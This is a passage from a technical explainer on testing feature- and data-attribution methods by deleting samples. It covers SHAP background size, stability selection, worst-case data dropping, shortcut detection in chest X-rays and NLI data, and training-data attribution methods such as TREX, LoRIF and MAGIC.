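Goldwasser and Hooker also give a formula for the number of draws needed to separate two features:

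draws per feature = (z / gap)² × (v₁ + v₂)

Here z is 1.96 for a 5% test, the gap is the difference between the two average scores, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the individual draws. If both variances are 0.25, the formula gives about 192 draws for a gap of 0.1 and about 768 for a gap of 0.05. Halving the gap quadruples the number of draws needed, so the same dataset can easily be large enough to determine some ranks but not others.

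### Changing the background samples

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from intensive-care records. To isolate the effect of the background, they kept the network and the 13,476 explained admissions fixed. They drew 100 backgrounds of each size, from 100 to 1,000 training samples, and compared the resulting rankings of 21 variables.

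They divided each ranking into quarters and compared the rankings with two measures. Jaccard similarity shows whether the same variables stay in a quarter. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, shows whether neighbouring variables stay together in the same order. Both are 1 for identical rankings.

| Part of the ranking | Jaccard, 100 samples | Jaccard, 1,000 samples | BLEU, 100 samples | BLEU, 1,000 samples |
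|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.478 | 0.657 |
| Second quarter | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.269 | 0.476 |
| Third quarter | 0.832 | 0.911 | 0.360 | 0.624 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.950 | 0.993 | 0.619 | 0.818 |

Variables mostly stayed in the same quarter of the ranking even with 100 background samples, the number SHAP's documentation suggests. Their exact order still varied with 1,000 samples. Yuan and colleagues recommend using as large a background as possible, although the computation required rises in proportion to its size.

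They also conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than those in the middle. Part of that pattern may come from the measures, because a variable can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction but a middle quarter in two. The middle would therefore look less stable even if every rank were equally noisy.

*The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) treats the background as an uncertain estimate of the real distribution and calculates the range of SHAP values consistent with that uncertainty. For one entry in a housing dataset, median income and proximity to the ocean were certain to be the top two features. But with a sample of 0.4% of the data, their ranges overlapped, so either could have ranked first.

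### Changing the training samples

Deleting training samples to test which features matter is an established idea in statistics. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced *stability selection* in 2010. It repeatedly draws a random half of the samples and runs a feature-selection method such as the Lasso on that half, then keeps the features selected in more than a set share of the runs.

The method comes with a bound on errors. If each run selects q of the p features on average, and the threshold is π (above one half), then

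expected number of irrelevant features kept ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

With 1,000 features, 20 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 0.5. The bound holds if every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be selected and the selection method does no worse than guessing. Most stability tests of importance rankings have no comparable guarantee.

Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their rank intervals to retrained models. They trained random forests on different samples of 3,000 cases from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and calculated permutation importance on the same 600 cases each time. The models had similar training accuracy, but the intervals from 10 models showed considerable uncertainty about the ranks.

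They also calculated intervals from 40 models. Adding models makes the average importance more precise, but it doesn't make any one model's ranking more stable. A developer who deploys a single model therefore also needs to know how much rankings vary between models.

Correlated features are a major reason for that variation. Suppose each retraining in the blood pressure example picks one of the two identical weight columns at random. In stability selection, each column would appear in about half the runs, so neither would reach a threshold of 0.6, even though weight is the best predictor.

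Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that no ranking method can avoid this problem entirely. When the model switches from relying on one of the two columns to relying on the other, a faithful method must reverse their order, while a stable method must keep it. A method can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the columns tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. They also found unstable importance rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

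Their remedy is to average the SHAP scores of at least 25 models and report ties where the order is unclear. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) instead recommends combining the models and explaining the combined model. This gave more consistent rankings across subsets of the data than averaging the separate models' importance scores. A developer can also deploy the combined model, so the ranking describes the model in use.

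### Other reasons for the ranking to change

The ranking may change even if no samples are deleted. In *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results*, Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024) trained random forests on a breast cancer dataset with two random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. With an 80/20 split, cell size ranked first under both seeds, but the order of the next four features changed.

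The explanation method can also add noise. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) repeated explanations of the same 500 text samples and found an average rank correlation of only 0.16 when the method used between 25 and 200 altered copies of each text. In contrast, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that SHAP gave almost identical scores on every run for two tabular datasets.

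The test needs a control in which the analyst repeats the whole procedure without deleting any samples. If rankings from repeated runs on the full data have an average correlation of 0.80, and deleting 20% of the samples lowers it to 0.78, the deletions account for very little of the instability.

Deleting training samples also tends to make the model less accurate, so a changed ranking may reflect a worse model rather than the chance selection of samples. Comparing the reduced-data rankings with each other helps to distinguish these causes. If they agree with each other but not with the original, the smaller sample size has probably changed what the model learns. If they also disagree among themselves, chance differences between the samples are a more likely cause. Neuhof and Benjamini avoid the problem by training every model on the same number of samples.

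Random deletion can remove every sample from a rare group. In Balfaqih and Arief's data, 14 of the 38 countries had fewer than 20 shipments. If a country has five shipments and the analyst deletes 80% of the data, the chance of losing all five is about one in three. The country's column then contains only zeros, and the model can't learn anything from it. Balfaqih and Arief kept the proportions of air and surface shipments constant in every split, but countries with few shipments can still disappear.

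Redundant samples, such as repeated scans of the same patient, make a ranking look too stable. Deleting whole patients is a better test of whether the ranking would hold for new patients.

### Stable but wrong

A ranking can stay the same under every random deletion and still be unfaithful to the model. For example, the Sobel filter would get a perfect score when training samples are deleted, because it doesn't use the model at all.

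Features that are selected consistently can also predict poorly. Kim and colleagues tested a method that refits the model on resampled data and keeps the features that most often rank near the top. On a robot-arm dataset with eight features, it selected the same five every time, but a linear model using those five achieved less than 8% of the full model's performance. The ordinary SHAP top five was just as stable, and a linear model using it achieved between 42% and 48%.

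Deleting samples at random can't expose a shortcut that is present in every sample. Balfaqih and Arief left freight cost out of their models because it directly reflects the mode of transport. If they had included it, it might well have ranked near the top in every subset, since the shortcut would have been in all of them. The ranking could have been stable and faithful to the model, but it would have revealed little about why some shipments go by air.

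Random deletion rarely removes all the samples on which a result depends. Suppose a feature ranks first only because of five unusual samples out of 1,000. If the analyst deletes 10% of the samples at random, the chance of deleting all five is about 1 in 100,000. Even in thousands of repeats, the analyst would probably never delete all five together, so finding them requires a deliberate search.

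## Deleting chosen samples to test a claim about a feature

An analyst can choose which samples to delete instead of deleting them at random. One option is to search for the few samples whose removal would overturn a conclusion. Another is to delete the samples that have a suspected feature, from either the test set or the training set.

### The smallest set that overturns a result

Many claims about a feature are based on its regression coefficient, the change in the predicted outcome when the feature rises by one unit. The claim may be that the coefficient is positive, or that it is *statistically significant*, which usually means at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how few samples an analyst would have to delete to overturn such a claim.

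Trying every set of samples takes too long. A dataset of 400 samples contains about a billion sets of four, and at one second per analysis they would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues therefore use a first-order approximation, which treats the effects of deleting different samples as if they simply added up:

1. Give every sample a weight of 1, so that deleting a sample means lowering its weight to 0.
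2. Calculate how fast the coefficient changes as each weight changes. This rate is the sample's *influence score*.
3. Sort the samples by score, and add up the scores from the top until the predicted change is large enough to overturn the claim.
4. Delete those samples and rerun the analysis.

For a regression on one feature with an average of zero, the score is

influence score = feature value × residual / sum of all squared feature values

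where the residual is the gap between the sample's actual outcome and the fitted line. A sample therefore needs both an unusual feature value and a large residual to score highly.

If the conclusion changes when the analyst reruns the analysis without the chosen samples, the analyst knows that removing this small set overturns it. If the conclusion doesn't change, removing some other small set might still overturn it.

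One of their examples is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. Access to loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, though this was not statistically significant. The approximation predicted that deleting one household would change the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and rerunning the analysis confirmed this. Deleting 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

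Another example is Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households. The original study found that non-poor households in the same villages also consumed more. In each of the two main survey periods, deleting three households made this result statistically insignificant. Broderick and colleagues describe the sample as about 10,000 households, but their percentages imply about 4,000 non-poor ones.

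Losing significance is a mild failure here, because both estimates started only 2.3 standard errors from zero and stayed positive after falling by about a quarter. Reversing their signs required deleting 21 and 30 households, respectively. The results for poor households were more robust, losing significance only after 146 and 435 deletions.

### Why data without outliers can be fragile

The Progresa researchers had already removed the households with the highest consumption, so extreme outcome values can't fully explain the fragility. Broderick and colleagues attribute it to a low *signal-to-noise ratio*. The signal is the change needed to overturn the conclusion, and the noise is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of samples. This multiplication removes the effect of the dataset's size.

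For example, suppose a million values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero. The top 1% of values average about 2.7, so deleting them lowers the mean by about 0.027 and makes it negative. The deleted values are the ordinary upper tail of a distribution that is very wide compared with its mean, and none of them is an outlier.

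More data would not help, because the top 1% of samples would still account for the same share of the mean even as the standard error shrank. With normally distributed influence scores, deleting 1% of the samples can reverse a sign whenever the signal-to-noise ratio is below about 0.027. Statistical significance requires a ratio of only 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of samples. Above about 5,400 samples, deleting 1% of them can therefore always reverse the sign of a barely significant result.

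Deleting a small share of the samples can overturn even results far from the significance threshold. In a study of about 23,000 people in Oregon, the estimated effect of Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, on whether people reported poor health was 5.5 standard errors from zero. Deleting 155 people (0.66%) from the data reversed the sign of the estimate. Outliers make such reversals easier because they increase the noise, but reversals can also happen without them.

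Ordinary noisy data can contain a small set of samples whose deletion reverses a result, so finding one doesn't show that the data are flawed. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) develop a test of whether a set's influence is larger than random sampling would produce. They split the remaining data into blocks, find the most influential set in each, and fit a distribution to these maximum influences. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of an influence at least as large as the one observed.

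In a dataset of Boston house prices, deleting 6 of 506 samples changed the coefficient for the local crime rate from −0.108 to −0.035 and made it statistically insignificant. The samples' influence was excessive according to the test (p = 0.001). In a law school dataset, deleting 77 of 20,800 samples reversed the sign of a coefficient for race, but their influence was within normal variation. Whether deleting samples reverses a sign is therefore a separate question from whether their influence is excessive. The test covers only linear regression and assumes that features and residuals are independent.

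### Where the approximation fails

The first-order approximation can miss the samples that matter most. Suppose a line fitted through the origin has a slope of −1 on the ordinary samples, whose squared feature values add up to 100. Two more samples each have a feature value of 100 and an outcome of 100. They pull the fitted slope up to 0.99, so their residuals are small.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for the change:

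change in slope = sum of (feature value × residual) over the deleted samples / sum of squared feature values over the remaining samples

For the two outliers, the numerator of this fraction is 199. The approximation divides it by the total for all the samples, 20,100, and predicts a change of 0.01. The correct divisor is the total for the remaining samples, 100, which gives a change of 1.99 and returns the slope to −1.

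Recalculating the exact effect of each single deletion doesn't solve the problem. Deleting either outlier alone lowers the slope only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the other outlier keeps the line nearly unchanged. Statisticians call this *masking*. Something similar happened in the OR model, where deleting either feature alone had no effect.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failures in realistic data. In a dataset on gene activity in mouse brain cells, deleting 172 of 65,539 samples reversed the relationship between two genes. Neither the first-order approximation nor adding up the exact effects of deleting each sample alone found a reversal, even when up to 656 samples could be deleted.

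The only method that passed all of their tests was a greedy search, which deletes the sample with the largest exact effect, refits the model and repeats. It took about 75 seconds on 75,000 samples with 50 features, compared with 0.03 seconds for the first-order approximation. They also recommend plotting the data, because a distant cluster that makes the approximation inaccurate is often easy to see.

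Greedy search can also fail, because it can't undo an early choice. The best set of three samples may not include the best single sample. Konrad and Kuschnig's exact algorithm avoids this problem for a single least-squares coefficient. It starts with an estimate of the largest possible change, uses the estimate to score every sample, and selects the top-scoring set. The change from deleting that set becomes the next estimate, and the process repeats until the set stops changing, usually after about three rounds.

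In a trial of small loans in Mongolia, one early choice led the greedy search to worse sets at every larger size. Huang and colleagues asked only whether a method could find some small set whose removal reverses the sign, so this doesn't contradict them. The exact search looks for the set with the largest effect, and greedy search usually came close to that effect even when it chose different samples.

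### Scoring the model without the suspected feature

An analyst who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can delete the test samples that carry it and score the unchanged model on the rest. Every remaining sample is real, so the test avoids the unnatural inputs that feature deletion creates.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used this design on a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the cases the classifier had missed and found that many had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the collapsed-lung images in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and 80% did.

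The researchers compared the groups by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure therefore hid poor performance on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

These results are from 2019, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging still concentrate in groups defined by shortcuts, such as marks specific to one hospital, and that developers often lack the records needed to identify those groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically by clustering the classifier's internal representations of the images. Drains appeared in 84% of the collapsed-lung images in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error cluster. The same method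 failed to separate the known groups in a dataset of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that, in general, clustering may fail because training tends to make networks discard irrelevant variation, so their representations may not reveal it.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the correct answer in them, often using words such as "nobody" and "no" to write a contradiction.

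A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right on 67% of the test samples in SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common class. Gururangan and colleagues labelled the samples it got right "easy" and the rest "hard". They then scored three leading models of the time on each group:

| Model | All samples | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
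| DAM | 84.7% | 69.4% | 92.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 71.3% | 92.6% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% |

They conclude that the models relied heavily on the clues. The gaps of 21 to 23 percentage points are consistent with that, but the models must also have used other information. A model that relied on exactly the same clues as the simple classifier would score 0% on the hard samples, because the classifier got all of those wrong.

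The hard samples contain clues too. *HypoNLI* (2020) counts a sample as hard when its word patterns point to the wrong label. In one such sample, the hypothesis describes a man "with no chest hair". The word "no" suggests a contradiction, but the premise implies the hypothesis. Deleting the samples in which a clue helps therefore leaves some in which it misleads, so even slight reliance on the clue could lower a model's score.

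### Retraining without samples that carry the feature

Deleting training samples tests whether those samples caused a model to rely on a feature. The analyst measures the reliance, deletes the suspected samples, retrains the model, and measures the reliance again on the same test set. If the feature is the word "no", the analyst can measure reliance by adding the word to a sentence or removing it and seeing how much the model's output changes.

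Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting all the easy samples from the training set, but warned that this could create a new clue. Suppose the three labels are equally common overall and 1,000 training hypotheses contain "no":

| Samples deleted | Contradictions left with "no" | Neutral left with "no" | Implied left with "no" | What "no" suggests to the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 100 | 100 | Contradiction |
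| All contradictions with "no" | 0 | 100 | 100 | Not a contradiction |
| 700 contradictions with "no" | 100 | 100 | 100 | No particular label |
| Everything with "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unpredictable, as the word never appeared in training |

The second row would replace one shortcut with another. The third is closest to what Gururangan and colleagues suggest, which is balancing the clues across labels rather than eliminating them. They also point out that models learn real skills from easy samples, such as recognising that a dog is an animal. A model trained without those samples may rely less on the shortcut but also learn fewer of these skills.

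If the model's reliance on "no" doesn't fall, the deleted samples may still have contributed to it, because other training samples can teach the same shortcut. If reliance does fall, the model may have switched to a related word, such as "nobody" or "never". Measuring reliance on the whole group of related words would reveal this.

An analyst may not know in advance which training samples shaped an explanation. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2024) propose a way to find the samples that influence the *cost of recourse*, which is how much a person would have to change to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Their algorithm trains a neural network on one sample at a time, in random order. After each step, it recalculates the average cost of recourse and attributes the change to the sample just used. It averages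 these attributions over many passes and restarts.

Calculating the exact cost after every step would be too slow, so the algorithm uses the difference between the network's raw scores for the two outcomes as a substitute. To test the selected samples, Artelt and Hammer delete the most influential 1% to 30%, retrain the network, and calculate the costs with three standard recourse methods, which is a fairer check than reusing the substitute. They also apply the algorithm to the gap in worst-case cost between men and women, so it can be used to investigate how a model handles a particular feature.

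Retraining can change which applicants are refused, so the average change that refused applicants need to be accepted can rise even if nobody needs a larger change. Suppose three refused applicants need changes of 1, 2 and 9, for an average of 4. If the new model accepts the first and treats the others as before, the average rises to 5.5. Comparing the changes needed by applicants whom both models refuse avoids this problem.

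### Matching the deleted samples

Samples that carry a feature usually differ from the rest in other ways. Deleting them from the test or training set changes the mix of easy and hard cases, the balance of classes and the severity of cases. The model's score, or its reliance on the feature, may change for any of these reasons.

A classifier can perform much worse on some cases just because they are harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture classifier that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, a difference that can be explained without a shortcut. They list several possible reasons for the chest-drain gap besides the drain itself, including that cases with drains were more common and more accurately labelled.

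Class balance affects some measures more than others. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of collapsed lungs, whether or not the patient has a drain, and the test set has 80 collapsed lungs with drains and 20 without. Suppose it also flags 9 healthy people. Then 80 of its 89 positive results are correct, or 90%. After the analyst deletes the cases with drains, 16 of 25 are correct, or 64%, even though the classifier doesn't use drains. AUC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the ratio of positives to negatives.

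The control deletes an equal number of samples that lack the feature but match the deleted ones in class, difficulty and severity. In another made-up test set, 100 collapsed lungs have drains (80 large collapses and 20 small ones) and 100 don't (20 large and 80 small). Model P does not use drains and detects 90% of large collapses and 50% of small ones. Model Q detects 95% of cases with drains and 50% of cases without, whatever their size. At most 20 large and 20 small cases can be matched across the two groups, so each deletion removes 40 samples, either all with drains or all without.

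| Cases deleted | Share found by model P | Share found by model Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 72.5% |
| All 100 with drains | 58% | 50% |
| 40 with drains (20 large, 20 small) | 70% | 67% |
| 40 without drains (20 large, 20 small) | 70% | 78% |

Deleting every case with a drain makes both models look dependent on drains. The matched deletions show that only model Q is.

When the deleted samples are training samples, the analyst should train several models after each kind of deletion and compare how much their reliance on the feature changes. Deleting random samples is a weaker control because it accounts for the smaller training set but not for changes in its make-up.

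Matching works only for differences the analyst can measure. Hospitals may not record the size of a collapse or the settings of the X-ray machine, and a difficulty score from the model under test may already reflect the shortcut. Annotators' ratings, or the errors of a model without access to the feature, are safer measures of difficulty.

A researcher who claims that the classifier relies on drains needs the matched comparison as a control. A hospital that wants to find untreated collapsed lungs does not need it, because the hospital should care about the AUC of 0.77 whatever caused it.

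## Deleting the training examples that an attribution ranks highest

*Data attribution* methods rank training samples instead of features, scoring each sample by how much it affected a model's output on a particular test sample. Researchers test these rankings by deleting the top-ranked training samples and retraining the model. This test can validate the importance of samples but not of features. It is still useful for judging feature deletion, because a fault that appears in both kinds of test probably comes from removal itself rather than from replacement values such as blacked-out pixels.

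### Removing training samples in steps

Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, adapted ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test for pixels, to training samples. Their explanation method, also called TREX, is for models that combine many decision trees. It treats two samples as similar if the trees send them to the same end points, and it fits a simpler model that approximates the original from these similarities. Each training sample then gets a score for each prediction:

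score = the sample's weight in the simpler model × its predicted label (+1 or −1) × its similarity to the test sample

The test has four steps:

1. Choose 50 test samples at random and score every training sample for each of them.
2. Combine the scores into one ranking, from the most positive influence to the most negative.
3. Delete the top 10% of the training samples, retrain the model and measure its performance.
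4. Continue in steps of 10% until 90% of the training samples are gone.

The better the ranking, the sooner and further performance should fall as the top-ranked examples are deleted. Brophy and Lowd ran this test 20 times on each of four tabular datasets, which had between 7,043 and 299,285 samples. Deleting the examples that TREX ranked highest generally caused the earliest and largest drops. However, they left out LeafInfluence, an established method for tree models, because it was too slow.

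Accuracy stayed fairly high on all four datasets even after 90% of the training data was deleted at random. One reason is that the data are redundant, so the model can learn most of what it needs from the remaining tenth. Another is that even a much cruder model would have been almost as accurate. On a dataset of employees' access requests, the tree model was 94.7% accurate and a simple nearest-neighbour model was 93.9% accurate.

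Brophy and Lowd also tested TREX on errors whose cause they knew. They reduced the number of 17-year-olds in an income dataset to 98 and labelled 83 of them as high earners, which caused wrong predictions for 17-year-olds in the test set. For one of these predictions, TREX assigned high similarity and a large influence to a cluster containing 97 of the 98. This is direct evidence that TREX can find the samples responsible for an error, but it covers only one prediction. Deleting any one of the 98 would probably have changed little, because the model could still learn the same false pattern from the others.

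### Leave-one-out retraining

*Leave-one-out retraining* measures the importance of a single training sample by training one model with it and another without it:

influence of sample k = output of the model trained on all samples − output of the model trained without k

Retraining with one sample left out at a time is the counterpart of leave-one-covariate-out, which drops one column at a time. With 50,000 samples, it would take 50,001 training runs, so most attribution methods estimate each sample's influence without retraining. *Influence functions*, for example, extend the first-order approximation from worst-case data dropping to neural networks. Researchers then retrain without a few samples to check the estimates.

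The estimates have often failed this check, and researchers disagree about why. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) summarises the dispute. One group found that influence estimates could differ from the results of actual retraining, depending on the network's depth and other settings. Another group attributed part of the difference to how the first group designed its evaluation.

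Noise between training runs is another possible explanation. Two networks trained on the same data differ because their starting weights and sample order are random. Suppose deleting one sample changes the output by 0.01 on average, while the output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst would need about 800 runs with the sample and 800 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error.

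Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues tested this explanation in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), using a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They compared the predicted and actual effects of deleting single training samples on the output for one test sample. The correlation was close to 0 for individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged each effect over hundreds of random seeds. The attribution method had therefore predicted the average effects well, but noise hid this in individual runs. The result covers only one small network, and few researchers would have enough compute for hundreds of runs per deleted sample on a large one.

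In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They randomly chose 50 of the 1,024 training passages to delete one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models with one passage missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed had the same starting weights and saw the remaining passages in the same order, which cancelled out much of the noise.

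The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF, Li and colleagues' influence-function method, and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier one. Both methods' predictions are therefore informative about single deletions. Li and colleagues did not report results with fewer than 50 seeds, so we can't tell how much the averaging helped. The remaining disagreement could come from errors in the estimates or from noise that 50 seeds did not remove.

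Averaging also hides how much the output varies between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random groups of training samples by how much deleting them changed the average output, and then by how much it changed the variance between runs. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their groups on the concrete data and 11% on handwritten digits, about what would be expected by chance. Deleting a group that has little effect on the average output can therefore still change how much the output varies.

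### Samples that hide each other

Leave-one-out retraining can underrate redundant samples, even with more training runs. If a dataset contains two copies of a sample, deleting one leaves the other in place, so both can score near zero even if the prediction depends on them.

Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) show in *Integrated Influence* that a training point can be redundant without having an exact copy. In their example, a model fits a smooth curve to a few points. Deleting one point leaves the curve unchanged because the model fits the same curve to its neighbours, so leave-one-out retraining assigns that point no influence on a test sample right beside it.

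Yang and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, but it correctly describes what would happen if only that point were missing. It does not measure everything the point contributes, just as a score of zero for each weight column in the blood pressure data did not mean that weight was irrelevant.

Their remedy is based on integrated gradients. It starts from a version of the dataset whose labels have been altered to remove information useful for the test sample. It then gradually returns all the labels to their real values, adding up each sample's effect along the way. Because all the labels change together, a sample can get credit for information it shares with its neighbours. The result depends on the altered labels, just as integrated gradients depend on the starting image.

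### Removing samples until a prediction flips

Deleting a group of samples can reveal importance that deleting them one at a time does not. In *prediction-flipping removal*, the analyst deletes the training samples ranked highest for one prediction, retrains the model, and repeats this with more samples until the predicted class changes. A ranking scores better if it needs fewer deletions to change the class.

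For example, suppose a model diagnoses a patient by a majority vote of the three most similar patients in its training data. The five most similar, in order, are sick, sick, sick, healthy and healthy, so the model predicts "sick". Deleting any one of the three sick patients brings in a healthy one, but the vote is still two to one for "sick". Leave-one-out retraining would therefore show that no single patient affects the diagnosis. Deleting two of the sick patients, however, changes the vote to two to one for "healthy".

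The number of deletions needed to flip a prediction depends on the prediction as well as the ranking. A borderline prediction may flip after very few deletions under any ranking, or just because the analyst retrained the model. The analyst should therefore compare rankings on the same predictions, and retrain several times on the full data to see how often those predictions flip without any deletions. Even a low count is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest set that would flip the prediction. Finding that set is a search problem like worst-case data dropping.

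Li and colleagues ran a related test that measures how much the output changes rather than whether it flips. They ranked 232,585 training passages by their influence on each of 10 test passages, deleted passages from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained GPT-2 small with three seeds. The table shows the average change in *perplexity*, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the test passage.

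| Training passages deleted | Change after deleting the top-ranked | Change after deleting the bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Li and colleagues point out that deleting data also shortens training, because the number of passes through the data stays the same. Both kinds of deletion shorten training equally, so this cannot explain the difference between the columns. The ranking clearly distinguishes passages that help with the test passage from those that do not. The deletion test provides weaker evidence about which attribution method is better. When top-ranked passages were deleted, LoRIF had a clear lead over LoGRA only at 25%, where perplexity rose by 13.11 under LoRIF's ranking and 12.71 under LoGRA's.

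### The linear datamodeling score

The *linear datamodeling score* tests whether attribution scores can predict the results of training on many different subsets of the data. The analyst draws M random subsets, trains a model on each, and records its output on one test sample. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of the scores of the samples in it:

predicted(S) = the sum of the scores of all training samples in S

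score of the method = Spearman correlation between predicted(S₁), …, predicted(S_M) and actual(S₁), …, actual(S_M)

Suppose four training samples have scores A = 3, B = 3, C = 2 and D = 1, and A and B are copies of each other. The output is the probability of the correct class.

| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Predicted rank | Actual output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
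| A, C | 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| C, D | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5. The prediction fails for the first two subsets because B adds little when A is already there. Adding up scores assumes that samples do not interact. When they do, no set of fixed scores can be right for every subset.

Noise between runs also limits the score. If the noise has the same variance as the real differences between subsets, even a perfect prediction of the average output would have an ordinary correlation of only about 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging five runs per subset raises this limit to about 0.91. Li and colleagues averaged five runs for each of 100 subsets, and LoRIF scored 0.34 with its best settings. Yang and colleagues trained one model on each of 5,000 subsets of a handwritten-digit dataset, and the four methods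 they compared scored between 0.10 and 0.16. Scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

The score uses only ranks, so multiplying every attribution by 100 would not change it. Hong and colleagues note that predictions for group deletions can have a high rank correlation but large absolute errors. The score is also a weak test of the top of the ranking, since each random subset mixes high-ranked and low-ranked samples.

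The deletion test exposes methods that find training samples which merely resemble the test sample. One method in Li and colleagues' comparison ranks passages by how similar their internal representations are to the test passage's. It scored only 0.01, so this kind of similarity was almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining.

### Fixing the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid noise between runs by fixing all the random choices in training, including the starting weights and the order of the data. They divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

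expected squared error = (prediction − average output over runs)² + variance of the output between runs

An attribution method can reduce the first part but not the second, because the differences between runs do not come from the data. With a fixed run, the second part is zero because retraining on the full data reproduces the same model. Any change after a deletion therefore comes from the deletion.

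Like worst-case data dropping, MAGIC predicts the effect of deleting samples by adding up the rates at which the output changes with each deleted sample's weight. The sum is a first-order approximation, but MAGIC calculates each rate exactly by working backwards through the whole training run.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their attribution method, MAGIC, by deleting random sets of 1% of the training samples and computing the linear datamodeling score. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On the language model Gemma-2B, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap may arise because existing methods are designed to predict the average over many training runs, while this test concerns only one.

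MAGIC's scores fell as the deletions grew towards 20% of the data. Holding the training run's randomness fixed removes noise, but the effect of deleting many samples together can still differ from the sum of their individual effects. For each test sample, the method also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so explaining 1,000 predictions would take as much compute as thousands of training runs.

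Training must also be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in a sample's weight causes only a small change in the rates. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point can fix this, but the method then cannot measure the influence of data used in those early steps.

Studying a fixed run can answer questions about one model, such as which samples led it to refuse a particular applicant. A developer choosing data for the next model needs to know the average effect over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging accurate predictions for many fixed runs would also give this average effect, but with more computation.

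### A unified account of attribution

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should study feature attribution and data attribution together with *component attribution*, which scores a model's internal parts, such as neurons. All three use removal, gradients and linear approximation. For example, *datamodels* fit a linear model to the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the data, much as LIME fits one to a model's outputs on masked images. Researchers have also used Shapley values to score features, training samples and neurons.

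Tests of all three often remove the items with the highest scores and measure the drop in performance. Zhang and colleagues also find shared problems, including results that change with the random seed and measures that disagree. They acknowledge the opposing view that the three fields have different purposes and may progress better separately. For removal tests, the comparison is useful because some confounds carry over and others do not:

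| Confound | Deleting features | Deleting training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Another feature replaces the deleted one | Another sample replaces the deleted one |
| Interaction | The effect depends on which features remain | The effect depends on which samples remain |
| Noise between training runs | Only with retraining | Yes, unless the analyst fixes the run |
| Choice of replacement value | Usually | No |
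| Malformed test inputs | Common with a fixed model | No |
| Changed training distribution | Only with retraining | Yes |

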